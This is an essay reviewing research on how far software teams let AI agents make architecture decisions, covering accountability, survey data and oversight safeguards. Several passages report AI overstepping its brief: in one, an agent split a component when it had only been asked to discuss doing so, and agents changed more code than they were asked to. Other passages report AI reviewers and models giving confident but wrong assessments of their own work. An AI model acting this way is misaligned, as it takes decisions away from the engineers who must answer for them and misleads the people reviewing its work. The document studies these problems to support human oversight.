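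An engineer who signs off an AI's proposal can examine the design first, whereas the lift acts before its owner or anyone else can look. Neither the lead developer nor the vendor can predict what a coding agent will propose, but an agent working at L3 has to wait for approval, so the lead developer only needs to judge the proposal. The gap appears at L4 and L5, where a change may take effect before anyone has looked at it. It can also appear at L3 if the proposal is too large or unfamiliar for the approver to judge.

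Matthias considers this remedy in a footnote about a system for diagnosing lung cancer. The "trivial solution" would be to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects it because the system was for places that had no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert in control, nobody would need the machine.

Software teams have experts but still use AI because it saves time. It does so only if the expert spends less time checking the design than they would have spent making it. A lead developer who studies the payments proposal for a week can answer for it, but may have saved little time. A lead developer who spends ten minutes on it is in nearly the same position as a clinic with no pathologist.

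### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person who gets the blame had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a moral crumple zone, protecting the technological system by absorbing the blame for its failure.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. While trying to clear a clogged pipe, maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also couldn't directly read the water level in an important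 tank. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

Early news reports blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But blaming only the operators leaves out the designers of the control room, the regulators, and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with that pipe.

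The shop's lead developer could end up in a similar position. Suppose an agent builds the payment service overnight, the head of engineering wants it live the next day, and the lead developer approves a change that would take a week to understand. The service then charges customers twice. The only name on the approval record is the lead developer's, not that of the head of engineering who set the date or whoever decided to use agents for payments.

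*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar case. An AI reviewer writes a confident but misleading security report, and a developer who relies on it too much approves the change. Liability for the resulting breach is then hard to place, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. The paper proposes that human reviewers keep the final authority to merge changes, backed by technical guardrails. This makes clear who approved a change, but if reviewers have no more time or information than before, it also creates a moral crumple zone, in which they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

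Under the accountability argument, companies have obligations too. If it is fair to question people only about what they chose or understood, a company that wants its engineers to answer for AI's designs must give them time to understand those designs and authority to refuse them. Anyone who clicked "approve" could be the one person punished, whether or not they could have prevented the harm.

Not every engineer who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to act on misleading instruments, but a lead developer who skims a proposal despite having a week to review it and the power to reject it is at fault. Other cases are less clear, such as when an engineer had time to check but trusted the AI more than they realised. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) uses the term "imperfect delegation"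 for several situations, including when people use a system because of influences they would reject if they were aware of them, and argues that it weakens the accountability of everyone involved.

### Systems too large for one person

The focus group wanted a human to be accountable but doubted that one human would always be enough. "A single person on a huge system will not be accepted," one participant said, adding that either the company that supplies the AI has to compensate for the damage, or the company that uses it needs "an appropriate amount of staff that can really oversee your system". The group spent less time on this topic than on others, so it didn't examine either idea closely.

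Vendor liability would compensate customers. Under Matthias's rule for candles, a manufacturer is responsible when its product departs from the specification, which suggests that vendor liability would work best for defects. If an agent's code charges a card twice, the shop can reasonably call that a defect. But the split may contain no defect. The new service could do exactly what the shop asked, with orders taking the expected 460 milliseconds, and the shop could still regret the trade-off. No vendor can sensibly guarantee that a customer won't regret its own priorities. Even for defects, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that blame is hard to assign to autonomous models under fault-based liability rules, and vendors' contracts may limit what they owe.

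Oversight staff would help with understanding, but their reviews would take time. Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues spent a median of about three hours a week on code review. Looking five years ahead, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. One respondent thought people would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

Suppose that agents at the shop propose 20 structural changes a week, and that judging one properly takes four hours. That makes 80 hours of work a week, enough to occupy two of the shop's fourteen engineers full-time. If the agents double their output, the shop needs four engineers for it. The shop could reduce this work by checking only the most critical changes closely, as the focus group recommended.

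If the oversight is divided, one engineer can answer for payments and another for orders, but the decision about where payments end and orders begin belongs to neither. Someone still has to answer for how the parts fit together, and on a huge system that may again be more than one person can understand.

Another participant was more relaxed about this, saying that engineers keep moving up a level of abstraction "and then you are there responsible". Programmers already answer for software without reading the machine instructions a compiler produces, but compilers are dependable enough that they rarely need to. An agent that decides how to divide up a shop's payments has not been shown to be that dependable.

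### Felt accountability in the survey data

If engineers keep decisions for themselves because they are accountable for them, those who feel more accountable for a task should be less willing to let AI make the decisions in it. The Microsoft survey allows a rough test. *AI Where It Matters*, by Choudhuri and colleagues, models how open developers were to AI support on a task and how often they used it. *You Shall Not Pass!*, also by Choudhuri and colleagues, models whether developers would let AI act (L3 or above) and whether they would let it decide (L4 or above). The table shows how each outcome varied with how accountable developers felt for a task and how far they saw it as part of their professional identity.

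| Outcome | Measure | Felt accountability | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to AI support | Standardised coefficient | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Use of AI | Standardised coefficient | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Letting AI act | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) |
| Letting AI decide | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |

A coefficient of 0.18 means that developers who rated their accountability one standard deviation higher used AI 0.18 standard deviations more, other things being equal. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. A developer with a 60% chance of letting AI act on a task would have about a 55% chance if their felt accountability were one standard deviation higher. A developer with a 25% chance of letting AI decide would have about a 21% chance if they identified with the task one standard deviation more, so these differences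 are small.

Developers who felt more accountable were more open to AI and used it more, but were less willing to let it act, probably because they used it to check their own work. One developer, who didn't want AI to handle any design work "given that I am accountable for it", still welcomed its feedback. At the shop, such a developer might ask an assistant to look for ways the split could fail, then have the engineers build it themselves.

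Choudhuri and colleagues found that feeling accountable predicted openness to AI and greater use of it only among the half of developers who were more enthusiastic about new technology. They suggest that the less enthusiastic developers lacked the habits that make AI useful for checking work, and so saw it as more trouble than it was worth when the stakes were high.

The last row of the table matters most for this argument because it covers letting AI decide, which had a statistically clear association with identity but not with felt accountability. The same was true in a model of all five levels of autonomy together, where the coefficient was −0.07 for accountability (p = 0.28) and −0.13 for identity (p = 0.017). Developers said they kept decisions because they had to answer for them, but their reluctance to let AI decide was more clearly tied to how much the work was part of who they were.

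The contrast is less clear than it looks, because an odds ratio of 0.91 with an interval from 0.76 to 1.09 is compatible with no association, but also with one as strong as that for identity. A second version of the model gave 0.85 for identity instead of 0.78, which narrows the difference further. The results also do not establish that accountability matters more for letting AI act than for letting it decide, since the two intervals mostly overlap.

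Developers felt more accountable for coding than for design but guarded design more closely, so felt accountability also can't explain that difference. The difference appeared in a model that controlled for accountability and the other ratings.

### What the correlations say about motives

Most developers felt highly accountable for system design. A regression relies on differences between developers, so if almost all of them feel accountable and keep design decisions for that reason, the association between feeling accountable and keeping the decision will be close to zero, even though accountability is their motive.

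The associations that did appear could have other explanations. Doing a task by hand may make people feel more responsible for it, so keeping AI out could be a cause of felt accountability rather than a result of it. Cautious people may both feel more accountable and trust AI less. The models also combine comparisons between different developers with comparisons between tasks done by the same developer, and the second kind is better evidence about motives. Choudhuri and colleagues say that they report associations, not causes.

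The rating also measures a feeling, while the argument is about having to answer to other people. Researchers could test that more directly by telling half of a group of engineers that they will have to defend a design before senior colleagues, telling the other half nothing, and comparing how much of the work each half leaves to AI. If the engineers who expected questions kept more of the decision, that would be much better evidence that accountability is the motive.

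The developers' own explanations are some evidence of their motives, but people don't always know why they hold on to a task. "Somebody has to answer for it" also sounds more respectable to an employer than "I like doing this part". An engineer can honestly give the first reason even when the second explains much of their reluctance to hand the task over.

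## Reasons other than accountability: context, judgement and craft

Engineers also give reasons other than accountability for making design decisions themselves. They say AI doesn't know enough about their company, falls back on familiar designs and makes up requirements. Many also enjoy design and worry about getting worse at it. Better models, or better information for them, could address the complaints about AI's work. But neither would make engineers happier to give up design, and both might make the loss of skill worse.

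### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Participants in the focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues said that AI doesn't know a team's skills, its company's strategy or the limits it works under. A Microsoft developer quoted by Choudhuri and colleagues preferred to handle a change personally if it needed "tribal knowledge not found within the repository". In the University of Cambridge's *How is GenAI changing the role of software architects?* (2026), the computer scientist Jasmin Jahić likewise says that AI has trouble with company-specific work because the model has never had the necessary data.

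Context here includes information an architect has to ask for, as well as the text that fits into a prompt. O'Reilly's *Software Architecture in an AI World* lists questions whose answers customers often leave unspoken. One is how often the software will need to change, which affects whether to build separate services or a single program.

An AI design assistant can learn from the online shop's code which parts of the program call the payments part, but not that two of the three payments engineers plan to leave in the spring, or that the directors hope to sell the payment system to other shops next year. The possible sales favour the split, but the departures would leave one engineer to run the new service alone.

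*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) gives this complaint some empirical support. It tested whether models could tell when code broke a recorded architecture decision. The models did well when the decision was visible in the code, and worse when checking it required knowledge of the organisation. One of them, Marco-o1, is small, at 7.6 billion parameters. A larger model would make fewer mistakes about what it can read, but it would still have no access to organisational knowledge that nobody wrote down.

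Better documentation seems to help AI tools assess architecture. *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (2026) compared two architects' assessments of two software projects with those of an AI tool called Quasar, using 25 statements about each project. Quasar came closer to the architects on the project with thorough documentation. Two projects are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with missing information causing much of the disagreement between AI tools and architects.

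The shop could therefore weaken this objection by writing more down, but it would have to know in advance which facts matter, and people leave some facts unwritten on purpose. For example, a head of engineering who is about to cut the payments team may not want to put that in a prompt.

### Familiar patterns and invented requirements

One Microsoft developer expected AI to use "the same known pattern regardless of the design particularities". *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) provides some evidence of sameness, though on a much smaller scale than architecture. The researchers had three models write a Java version of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, and compared the programs with postgraduate students' work on the same assignment. The rules contain six concepts that a programmer might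 turn into classes: the board, game, player, pit, and two kinds of pit called houses and stores.

The prompt advised GPT-5.4 to build its classes around the concepts in the requirements. In 90 runs, it always made classes for the board and the player, made one for the game in 99% of runs and one for pits in 1%, and never made one for houses or stores. Students who took the course in 2021, before AI coding tools were common, varied far more. Each of the six concepts had a class in between 63% and 86% of their programs. The work of students from 2024 was closer to the AI's on many measures, but nobody recorded which of them had used AI.

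Running one model 90 times is a bit like asking one person 90 times, so some sameness in the answers is unsurprising. The sameness matters because many companies use the same few models, whereas no human designer works for all of those companies.

A model may recommend a pattern because it is common. Online shops are a stock example in writing about splitting software into separate services, so an assistant may well recommend the split to a shop whose fourteen engineers don't need it. A familiar design isn't necessarily bad, though, and a shop has good reason to want a conventional payment system.

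An AI's early suggestions can also narrow what people consider. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Cha and colleagues, 2026), professionals often gained insights by questioning a model's answers, but some anchored on an early idea and cut their exploration short.

A more serious complaint is that AI invents requirements. One Microsoft developer wrote, "I don't trust the AI to design anything; it hallucinates." A focus group participant found that after a one-line prompt the AI "assumes things that I thought a different way", so the participant now starts with a detailed plan. AI can also invent decisions. The tool in *GADR* (2026), which drafts architecture decision records from meeting transcripts, sometimes recorded tentative discussion as an accepted decision.

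Human designers fill gaps too, since no brief is complete, but this causes problems when nobody notices the assumptions. If the assistant assumes that refunds must reach customers within a day, it may propose a more complicated service than the shop needs, and the lead developer may mistake the assumption for a fact about the business.

### Enjoyment and practice

Some engineers would still want to do the design themselves even if an AI made none of these mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues explain this with Hackman and Oldham's theory of work design, in which people find work meaningful partly because they complete a recognisable whole and have a say in how they do it. An engineer who works out how the payment service should behave can later call it their own, whereas checking a finished design is only part of the job. The survey only partly supports this explanation, because developers who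 identified more strongly with a task were less open to AI support for it but used AI more.

Enjoyment is a good reason for an engineer to keep doing design work, but a weaker one for the company, because its customers don't care whether the engineer enjoyed it. Choudhuri and colleagues answer that satisfaction makes productivity last. That may be true, but their survey didn't measure how well developers worked or how long they stayed.

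The fear of losing skill gives the company a more direct interest. A focus group participant compared architects to pilots, who are required by aviation authorities to fly for a certain time without the autopilot. The group partly agreed that programming was more at risk than architecture, because architecture has always been about decisions and trade-offs rather than translating specifications into code. This is reassuring only if architects keep making the decisions.

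According to Jahić, experienced architects get the most out of AI because they can quickly tell which of its results are useful. Jahić worries that juniors who rely on it too early may never develop this skill, leaving companies with fewer people able to judge its work. Focus group participants had noticed a related loss, as juniors now ask the AI their questions instead of asking a senior colleague.

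The evidence for skill loss among architects is thin. Kooy, Piest and Bemthuis (2025), in *Impact and Implications of Generative AI for Enterprise Architects in Agile Environments*, reviewed 33 studies that they found in February 2025. They say that relying too much on AI could damage architects' analytical judgement and design skills, but they cite only one study for this in their summary of challenges.

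Still, the worry is plausible, and the focus group's rule could make the problem worse. The shop may face a decision as large as the payments split only once in several years, so its engineers get little practice at such decisions even without AI. They learn on smaller ones, such as where to put the refund code. A team that checks AI's work according to criticality will hand those smaller decisions to AI first.

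### Which part of the boundary should move

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues give two reasons developers limit AI's role, and expect only the first to change. The first is the weakness of current tools. Developers hesitated to delegate because AI misread the context and gave wrong answers confidently, which Choudhuri and colleagues say "may shift" as models improve. The second is agency, developers' wish to keep control of their work. Developers want AI to produce alternative designs without choosing one, and to find problems in code without approving it. Choudhuri and colleagues consider these limits deliberate and independent of what a model can do.

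This is more careful than the paper's introduction, which says the boundary did not reflect capability at all. It also fits the quotations better, since many of the developers were complaining about bad tools.

The tools have improved since the developers made their complaints in July 2025. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of real software projects. Each agent had to build on its own earlier code without being told whether that code was right. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the chains, Opus 5 completed 62% and Opus 5.5 completed 67%. These are coding tasks, not architecture decisions, but the results show how quickly a complaint about unreliable tools can go out of date.

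The forecast that the other part will last has weaker support. It rests on a single survey of what developers said they wanted, which can't show whether their preferences are stable. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may ask for capabilities they would not keep using. Developers may likewise insist on limits they would later drop. Someone who wrote in July 2025 that AI should never settle a design had probably never worked with an AI whose designs were reliably good.

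The two parts are also hard to separate in people's answers. The developer who wanted to keep critical trade-offs gave three reasons in one sentence: deep domain knowledge, long-term vision and accountability. An AI could acquire the domain knowledge and perhaps some of the vision, but nobody asked whether the developer would still want to keep those trade-offs if it did.

The boundary might move even if the wish lasts, because developers don't set it alone. A company that wants faster releases could give its agents more freedom whatever its engineers prefer. But enjoyment of design doesn't depend on AI being bad at it, so there is reason to think the wish will outlast the present tools. Van Heesch and colleagues leave open whether such tensions are temporary or a permanent part of the work. A better test would ask the same developers the same questions again after they had used stronger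 models.

Loss of skill is a separate reason for engineers to keep making architectural decisions themselves. It becomes stronger as models improve, because engineers who can safely delegate more will practise less.

### How AI designs compare with human ones

In the most direct comparison so far, *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design*, Cervantes, Cai and Kazman (2026) examined the choices that language models and human architects made on several design problems. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted the suggestions, because the models frequently lacked context and were inconsistent. Cervantes and colleagues conclude that people still need to make the final decisions. They recommend using the models to generate options, as a sounding board, as a creative prompt and for teaching.

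But disagreement doesn't show which was right. If an architect and a model differ over the payments split, the architect may have information the model lacks, or may just prefer what worked at a previous job. The article came out in 2026, so its models probably date from 2025 or earlier.

The same three researchers, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, are more positive about a structured process. In *Better Together*, they led a model through attribute-driven design, a method that builds up an architecture in steps from the qualities the system needs. Four professional architects evaluated a resulting design. The AI's architectures met the main requirements, but the researchers argue that the most critical and nuanced decisions still need human guidance. In an earlier paper, *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025), they called design a creative act better done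 by a person and a model together, though they gave this as their opinion "at this time".

AI did better in a blind comparison. In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026), Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 in May and June 2025 to divide two small systems, an online bookstore and a veterinary clinic, into separate services. They gave the model only the written requirements and, in one condition, an example of how to divide up a different system. The table compares its designs with the existing open-source versions, which had 14 services and 38 links between them.

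| Design by o3 | Services matched | Extra services | Links matched | Extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an example | 11 of 14 | 3 | 32 of 38 | 34 |
| With an example | 14 of 14 | 1 | 36 of 38 | 14 |

Without an example, o3 connected almost everything to everything else. The existing version is only one possible design, so an extra link isn't always a mistake. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore also recruited six experienced designers of distributed systems to rate all three designs without knowing where each came from.

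The experts gave the designs made with an example the highest marks on nearly every measure. For the bookstore, these designs scored 4.75 out of 5 for correctness and 4.5 for plausibility. The designs made without an example scored only 2 for plausibility on both systems, and one expert warned that the one they reviewed would be hard to maintain. The existing bookstore fell between the two overall, and reviewers criticised it for putting too much logic in its order service.

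So a mid-2025 model given one example produced designs that experts preferred to ones people had built. But Albuquerque and colleagues ran each condition only once per system. An average of 4.75 can't come from six whole-number ratings, so some scores may be missing or the experts may have used half marks. Both existing systems are public, and o3 may have seen them in training. The human designs came from small open-source projects and weren't made to compete in a comparison. The experts also judged how well each design fitted its requirements, not whether dividing the system was worth doing, which is the hard part of the shop's decision.

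Later models have given mixed results on smaller design tasks. *OODEval* (2026) found that the best models it tested came close to the average undergraduate at object-oriented design, the arrangement of code into classes, but were well behind the best students, who scored above 99%. The Kalah study used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. The AI programs were generally simpler than the students' and mostly had fewer signs of poor structure, but Zhang and colleagues attributed much of this to oversimplification. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the entire game into one class when given no design advice, and typically used four when given detailed advice.

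Mehra (2026), in *Think Before You Code*, compared models' comments on software issues with what people had said in the original discussions. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a score of 0.436. But when a model's comments differ from people's, the score doesn't show whether they are worse or better. Other models had also extracted the human arguments used as the standard.

None of these studies made the comparison needed to test the argument, in which judges would compare a model from late 2026 with an experienced architect on a real trade-off without knowing which was which.

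### The case for letting the AI decide

One opposing argument is that an AI could improve on the usual decision at a company like the shop without matching an expert. Cervantes and colleagues compared models with architects, but most of the teams in the survey by Borowa and colleagues had no formal architect.

People also have the faults they find in AI. They forget why they made a decision, take the reasons with them when they leave the company, and settle on familiar designs. "Too often we just have one idea," a Microsoft developer said about the early stage of technical research. An AI assistant with access to the shop's code, tickets, records and plans could have more information about payments than a lead developer who joined last year. Jahić, who is sceptical about AI on large problems, still credits it with finding complex dependencies that people struggle to identify.

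If such an assistant also weighed the options better than the typical engineer, human control would make some decisions worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lead developer and the assistant disagree on 20 decisions, and the assistant turns out to be right on 12 and the lead developer on eight. If the lead developer always had the final say, the shop would get four fewer decisions right than if it always followed the assistant.

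This doesn't mean the lead developer should always defer to the assistant. Suppose five of the lead developer's eight good calls depended on information the assistant couldn't have had, such as the planned departures. A lead developer who insisted on those five and accepted the assistant's choice on the other 15 would get 17 of the 20 right, more than either would alone. The human veto improves decisions if engineers can tell when they have relevant information that the AI lacks, but it makes decisions worse if they use it whenever a proposal looks unfamiliar.

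Some engineers who use AI tools are already inclined to let them make decisions. One focus group participant saw no point in doing what the AI could do itself. Another claimed that one architect with AI could now do the work of a team, which drew the reply "tell that to the enterprise". Neither remark came with a record of how the AI's decisions turned out.

The case is weakest in assuming that the AI weighs options better. Cuadron and Gupta found that once tests had confirmed that an agent's code worked, it was nearly as good a base for later work as human code. The next request succeeded 95.9% of the time on Opus 5.5's own verified code and 96.5% of the time on human code. But they also found that when models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, judged whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

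The agents completed 59% of the chains instead of 51% when they learned from an outside check that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it. The shop can run similar tests on the code of a new payment service, but it has no such test for the decision to build one. The nearest equivalent is trouble with refunds in the accounts, which might take a year to appear.

### The payments decision with full context

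Suppose the lead developer writes everything down for the assistant, including the planned departures, the possible sale, the budget and the history of past releases. The table shows how this would affect each reason for having a human make the decision.

| Reason | How it applies to payments | Would more context remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The assistant doesn't know that two engineers are leaving | Yes, for every fact that somebody writes down |
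| Familiar patterns | It may propose separate services because many shops have them | Partly, since it could allow for the small team but might still fall back on the pattern |
| Invented requirements | It may assume a one-day limit on refunds | Mostly, because it would have fewer gaps to fill |
| Enjoyment of design | The payments engineers want to work out the service themselves | No |
| Loss of skill | They would get no practice for the next large decision | No, and a better-informed assistant would probably take over more of the work |

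It is harder to say where judgement about priorities belongs. The lead developer could tell the assistant that quicker releases matter more than 60 milliseconds on each order, and the assistant could then work out which design follows. The developer would still be making an important decision, but about what the shop wants rather than how its program is divided. However, people often discover what they want by looking at real options. The head of engineering may favour quicker releases until they read in the assistant's proposal that lost replies could leave customers charged twice.

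Sometimes the shop hasn't agreed on its priorities. The head of engineering may want quicker releases while the head of finance wants no changes to refunds before the end of the year. The assistant can set out what the shop would give up with each choice, but it can't find out from any document whose wish comes first, because the two of them haven't settled that yet.

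## The oversight engineers want over proposed designs and changes

Engineers who want to make design decisions themselves still have to say what an AI tool may do before and after the decision. Microsoft's developers have given the most detailed answers so far. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues used the developers' written survey answers to describe 22 tools they wanted, five of them for design and planning, and listed what each tool must not do. Those lists turn developers' preference for bounded delegation into requirements that somebody could build and test.

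### Five tools for design and planning

The percentages in the table are shares of the 223 developers who gave substantive answers about design and planning.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning workbench (30.5%) | An approved design, the team's planning template, records of similar tasks | Draft tasks with dependencies, estimates and a schedule | Assign work to people, message colleagues without permission, or change the plan by itself |
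| Architecture studio (27.8%) | Goals, constraints, past architecture decision records (ADRs), lists of existing services | Several distinct designs with their trade-offs compared | Settle the design, or produce one in a single pass without asking for context |
| Trade-off and risk analyser (20.6%) | A proposed design, its diagrams and its requirements | Gaps, hidden dependencies, what-if scenarios and a table of trade-offs | Make the final decision, or criticise without evidence |
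| Decision history (19.7%) | Code history, documents, tickets, notes, and conversations people agree to share | A dated chain of decisions with links to the originals | Invent missing reasons, or cross limits on sensitive data |
| Design document workspace (15.2%) | Notes, transcripts, outlines, selected code changes | A structured document and editable diagrams, with sources | Assume missing requirements silently, or write a document the author can't steer |

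Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) sorted the answers under the researchers' supervision. The models agreed closely (mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), although all three could have made the same mistakes.

The researchers then combined related themes into tools, so perhaps no single developer asked for everything in any one tool. The percentages apply to the help, not the limits, so it's unclear how many developers would insist on any particular "must not".

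The planning workbench is used after the team has approved a design. At the online shop, the lead developer would give it the plan for a separate payment service. The tool would break the 24 engineer-weeks of work into tasks, mark its assumptions, estimate each task from similar past work and suggest an order. After the engineers edited and accepted the result, it would copy the tasks into the team's tracker and later draft progress reports. Several of its limits protect colleagues more than the design. For example, it would not assign the refund work to a particular payments engineer, because nobody had asked for a tool that manages people.

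The architecture studio is used earlier. It keeps a record of the goals, the open questions, the options explored and the reason for adding or dropping each one. It has to offer substantially different designs and ask a question whenever a missing fact would change the design. One developer wanted "a thoughtful collaborator, not just a generator". For payments, the studio might compare the separate service with the current arrangement and with a stricter boundary inside the existing program.

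The analyser would reconstruct the system's parts from documents and diagrams, check the design against each requirement, and look for dependencies the design omits. It might find that the shop's accounting software reads the payments database directly, a connection the split would break. It would run what-if scenarios, such as the card provider going down for ten minutes. Where it lacked information, it would identify which decision depended on the missing fact and request that fact.

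Developers wanted the decision history to answer questions such as why the team made a choice and which later components depend on it. An ordinary search can find an old document that mentions payments, but this tool would also have to work out whether a later decision replaced it. One developer said the links matter because "if I can't tell why it's suggesting [something]", there is no way to tell whether the AI made it up.

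The document workspace is the least ambitious of the five, and developers thought AI already wrote adequate first drafts from well-specified material. They had more trouble with revision. They wanted to change one section without the AI rewriting the others, and to keep the diagrams consistent with the text. The tool would also label each section as supported by a source, inferred or awaiting confirmation, so the lead developer could see which reasons in an ADR came from the team and which from the AI.

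### Four safeguards

Four limits recurred across all 22 tools, and Choudhuri and colleagues treat them as general safeguards.

A declared scope of authority limits what the tool may work on and requires it to stop when a decision needs human judgement. This guards against overreach, as when a focus group participant discussed separating a component with Claude and Claude went ahead and separated it. The shop's lead developer could ask the tool to compare ways of separating payments and forbid it to change any code.

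Provenance, a trace from each statement back to its source, helps engineers catch invented or outdated reasons that read like facts. Suppose an assistant reports that payments must stay in the main program because the auditors require it. If the report links to its source, the lead developer might find a six-year-old note about a rule that no longer applies. Someone still has to open the link and check, since a real source may not support the claim.

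The third safeguard requires the tool to report when evidence is missing or its confidence is low. This guards against confident but wrong answers that mislead a team. One developer wanted an AI code reviewer to list what it had checked and how confident it was, so that human reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Another wanted the tool to recognize when it couldn't do something and "abort with that information, rather than making some assumptions".

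This is probably the weakest of the four, because it depends on how well the model can predict its own errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, models did barely better than chance at judging whether finished code was correct. The document workspace's labels are easier to trust, since a person can check whether a source exists.

Developers were slightly more forgiving of errors in design than in coding. For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers to pick the five most important of eight properties of AI tools. In their model, a developer with average experience and attitudes had about a 95% chance of picking reliability and safety for development work and about a 90% chance for design and planning. The chance of picking "goal maintenance", the AI's ability to keep up with changing aims, was about 82% for development and 87% for design and planning. One developer said,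 "Creativity of AI is important; I'm willing to tolerate errors." That attitude makes sense when the AI is listing options, because a bad idea wastes only a few minutes, but it makes much less sense when the AI is stating what the card provider's contract allows.

Least access means giving the tool only the permissions it needs, with strict boundaries around sensitive data, to limit the damage from a mistake or a leak. "AI is not a system administrator," wrote a developer who would let it only read and raise alerts. An assistant comparing designs for the shop doesn't need customers' card details or permission to change the live system.

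This safeguard conflicts with the complaint that AI lacks context. The decision history needs tickets, notes and conversations to be useful, but some of these contain private information, such as the two engineers' planned departures. The lead developer can partly avoid this conflict by giving the assistant the consequence without the reason, for instance by telling it to assume that one engineer will run the new service.

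### Small changes and no unrequested restructuring

Developers wanted similar limits on tools that change code. Half of the 353 who wrote substantive answers about development wanted help clearing up technical debt, the maintenance work that builds up in an old codebase, but they wanted it done in small pieces. One wrote, "I want small PR's [pull requests] with incremental steps." Another didn't want a tool to make large changes without consulting them, because "next thing I know there are new classes and new files".

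Choudhuri and colleagues turn this into a tool that keeps its changes within a size limit the team can set. It analyzes how the team has solved similar problems, makes one small change at a time, and stops with an explanation if a step fails or its confidence drops. It may not add classes or files or restructure anything outside its task without approval. It must also leave alone any untidy code next to the part it is working on.

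These demands fit the difficulties engineers report with reviewing AI-generated code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of coding-agent users found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code, 57% paid more attention to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that AI tools only suggest changes by default, group related edits with the reasons for them, make changes reversible and ask for explicit approval.

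However, a structural decision is still a big one when it is carried out in small steps. An agent could separate the shop's payments in 30 pull requests. The first might move the refund code into its own folder, and the next might tidy up how other parts of the program call it. Each would be easy to review and sensible by itself. By the twentieth, most of the split would be in place, although nobody had approved it. The lead developer therefore has to approve the overall design first and then judge each small change against it.

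Eighteen percent of the developers wanted AI to maintain a map of the code, its tests and past discussions, and to report what a change would affect before anyone started editing. Such a report on the first pull request might show that moving the refund code only made sense as preparation for a separate service.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Oversight can start well before there is a change to approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervised software agents. Their oversight took at least four forms: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Setting limits and planning can prevent mistakes that review could only catch afterwards. Relying on review alone is also risky because some of the developers found agents'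 code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

Agents can also pause on their own to check in with the user. Of the users Wu and colleagues asked, 65% wanted this before an agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it when instructions were ambiguous.

In the survey, 59% of people who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted a check-in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Since 51% of users gave that reason for stepping in, somewhat under half of all users must have wanted this check-in. Similarly, 66% of those who had corrected a misunderstanding wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. People seem to ask for pauses where they have seen agents go wrong, although the associations are modest and the survey can't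 show which came first.

The most popular check-in doesn't match the most common problem. Users mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed too much (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. These findings may still be consistent, because a rare mistake in a live payment system can do more harm than many misunderstandings.

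Both of the leading check-ins would be awkward at the shop. Nearly all payment code is critical, so an agent that paused before every critical change would pause constantly while building the new service. Pausing for ambiguity would be more useful if the agent could recognize ambiguity. "Make payments easier to release" could mean a separate service or just better tests, but an agent that assumes the first may not notice the ambiguity and so may not ask.

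Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. The agent states what it is about to do whether or not it has doubts, so the lead developer can correct any misunderstanding before the agent writes any code.

### What would earn an agent more freedom

The same survey asked people what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues sorted the 175 usable answers into four categories and named three of them with words from one answer, "making autonomy bounded, observable and reversible". An agent is bounded if it works within permissions and approval points that people have set, observable if it shows what it does and why, and reversible if people can undo its mistakes or contain the damage.

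The fourth category, reliability, was the most common, at 66%. In 35% of the answers, respondents asked for agents to be observable, in 34% for them to be bounded and in 19% for them to be reversible. They mentioned at least one of those three in 59% of the answers.

The other 41% mentioned none of them. Better work alone might lead many of those users to give an agent more freedom. That fits poorly with the idea that the limits engineers set have little to do with what AI can do, although the question was about coding agents in general, not who should choose an architecture.

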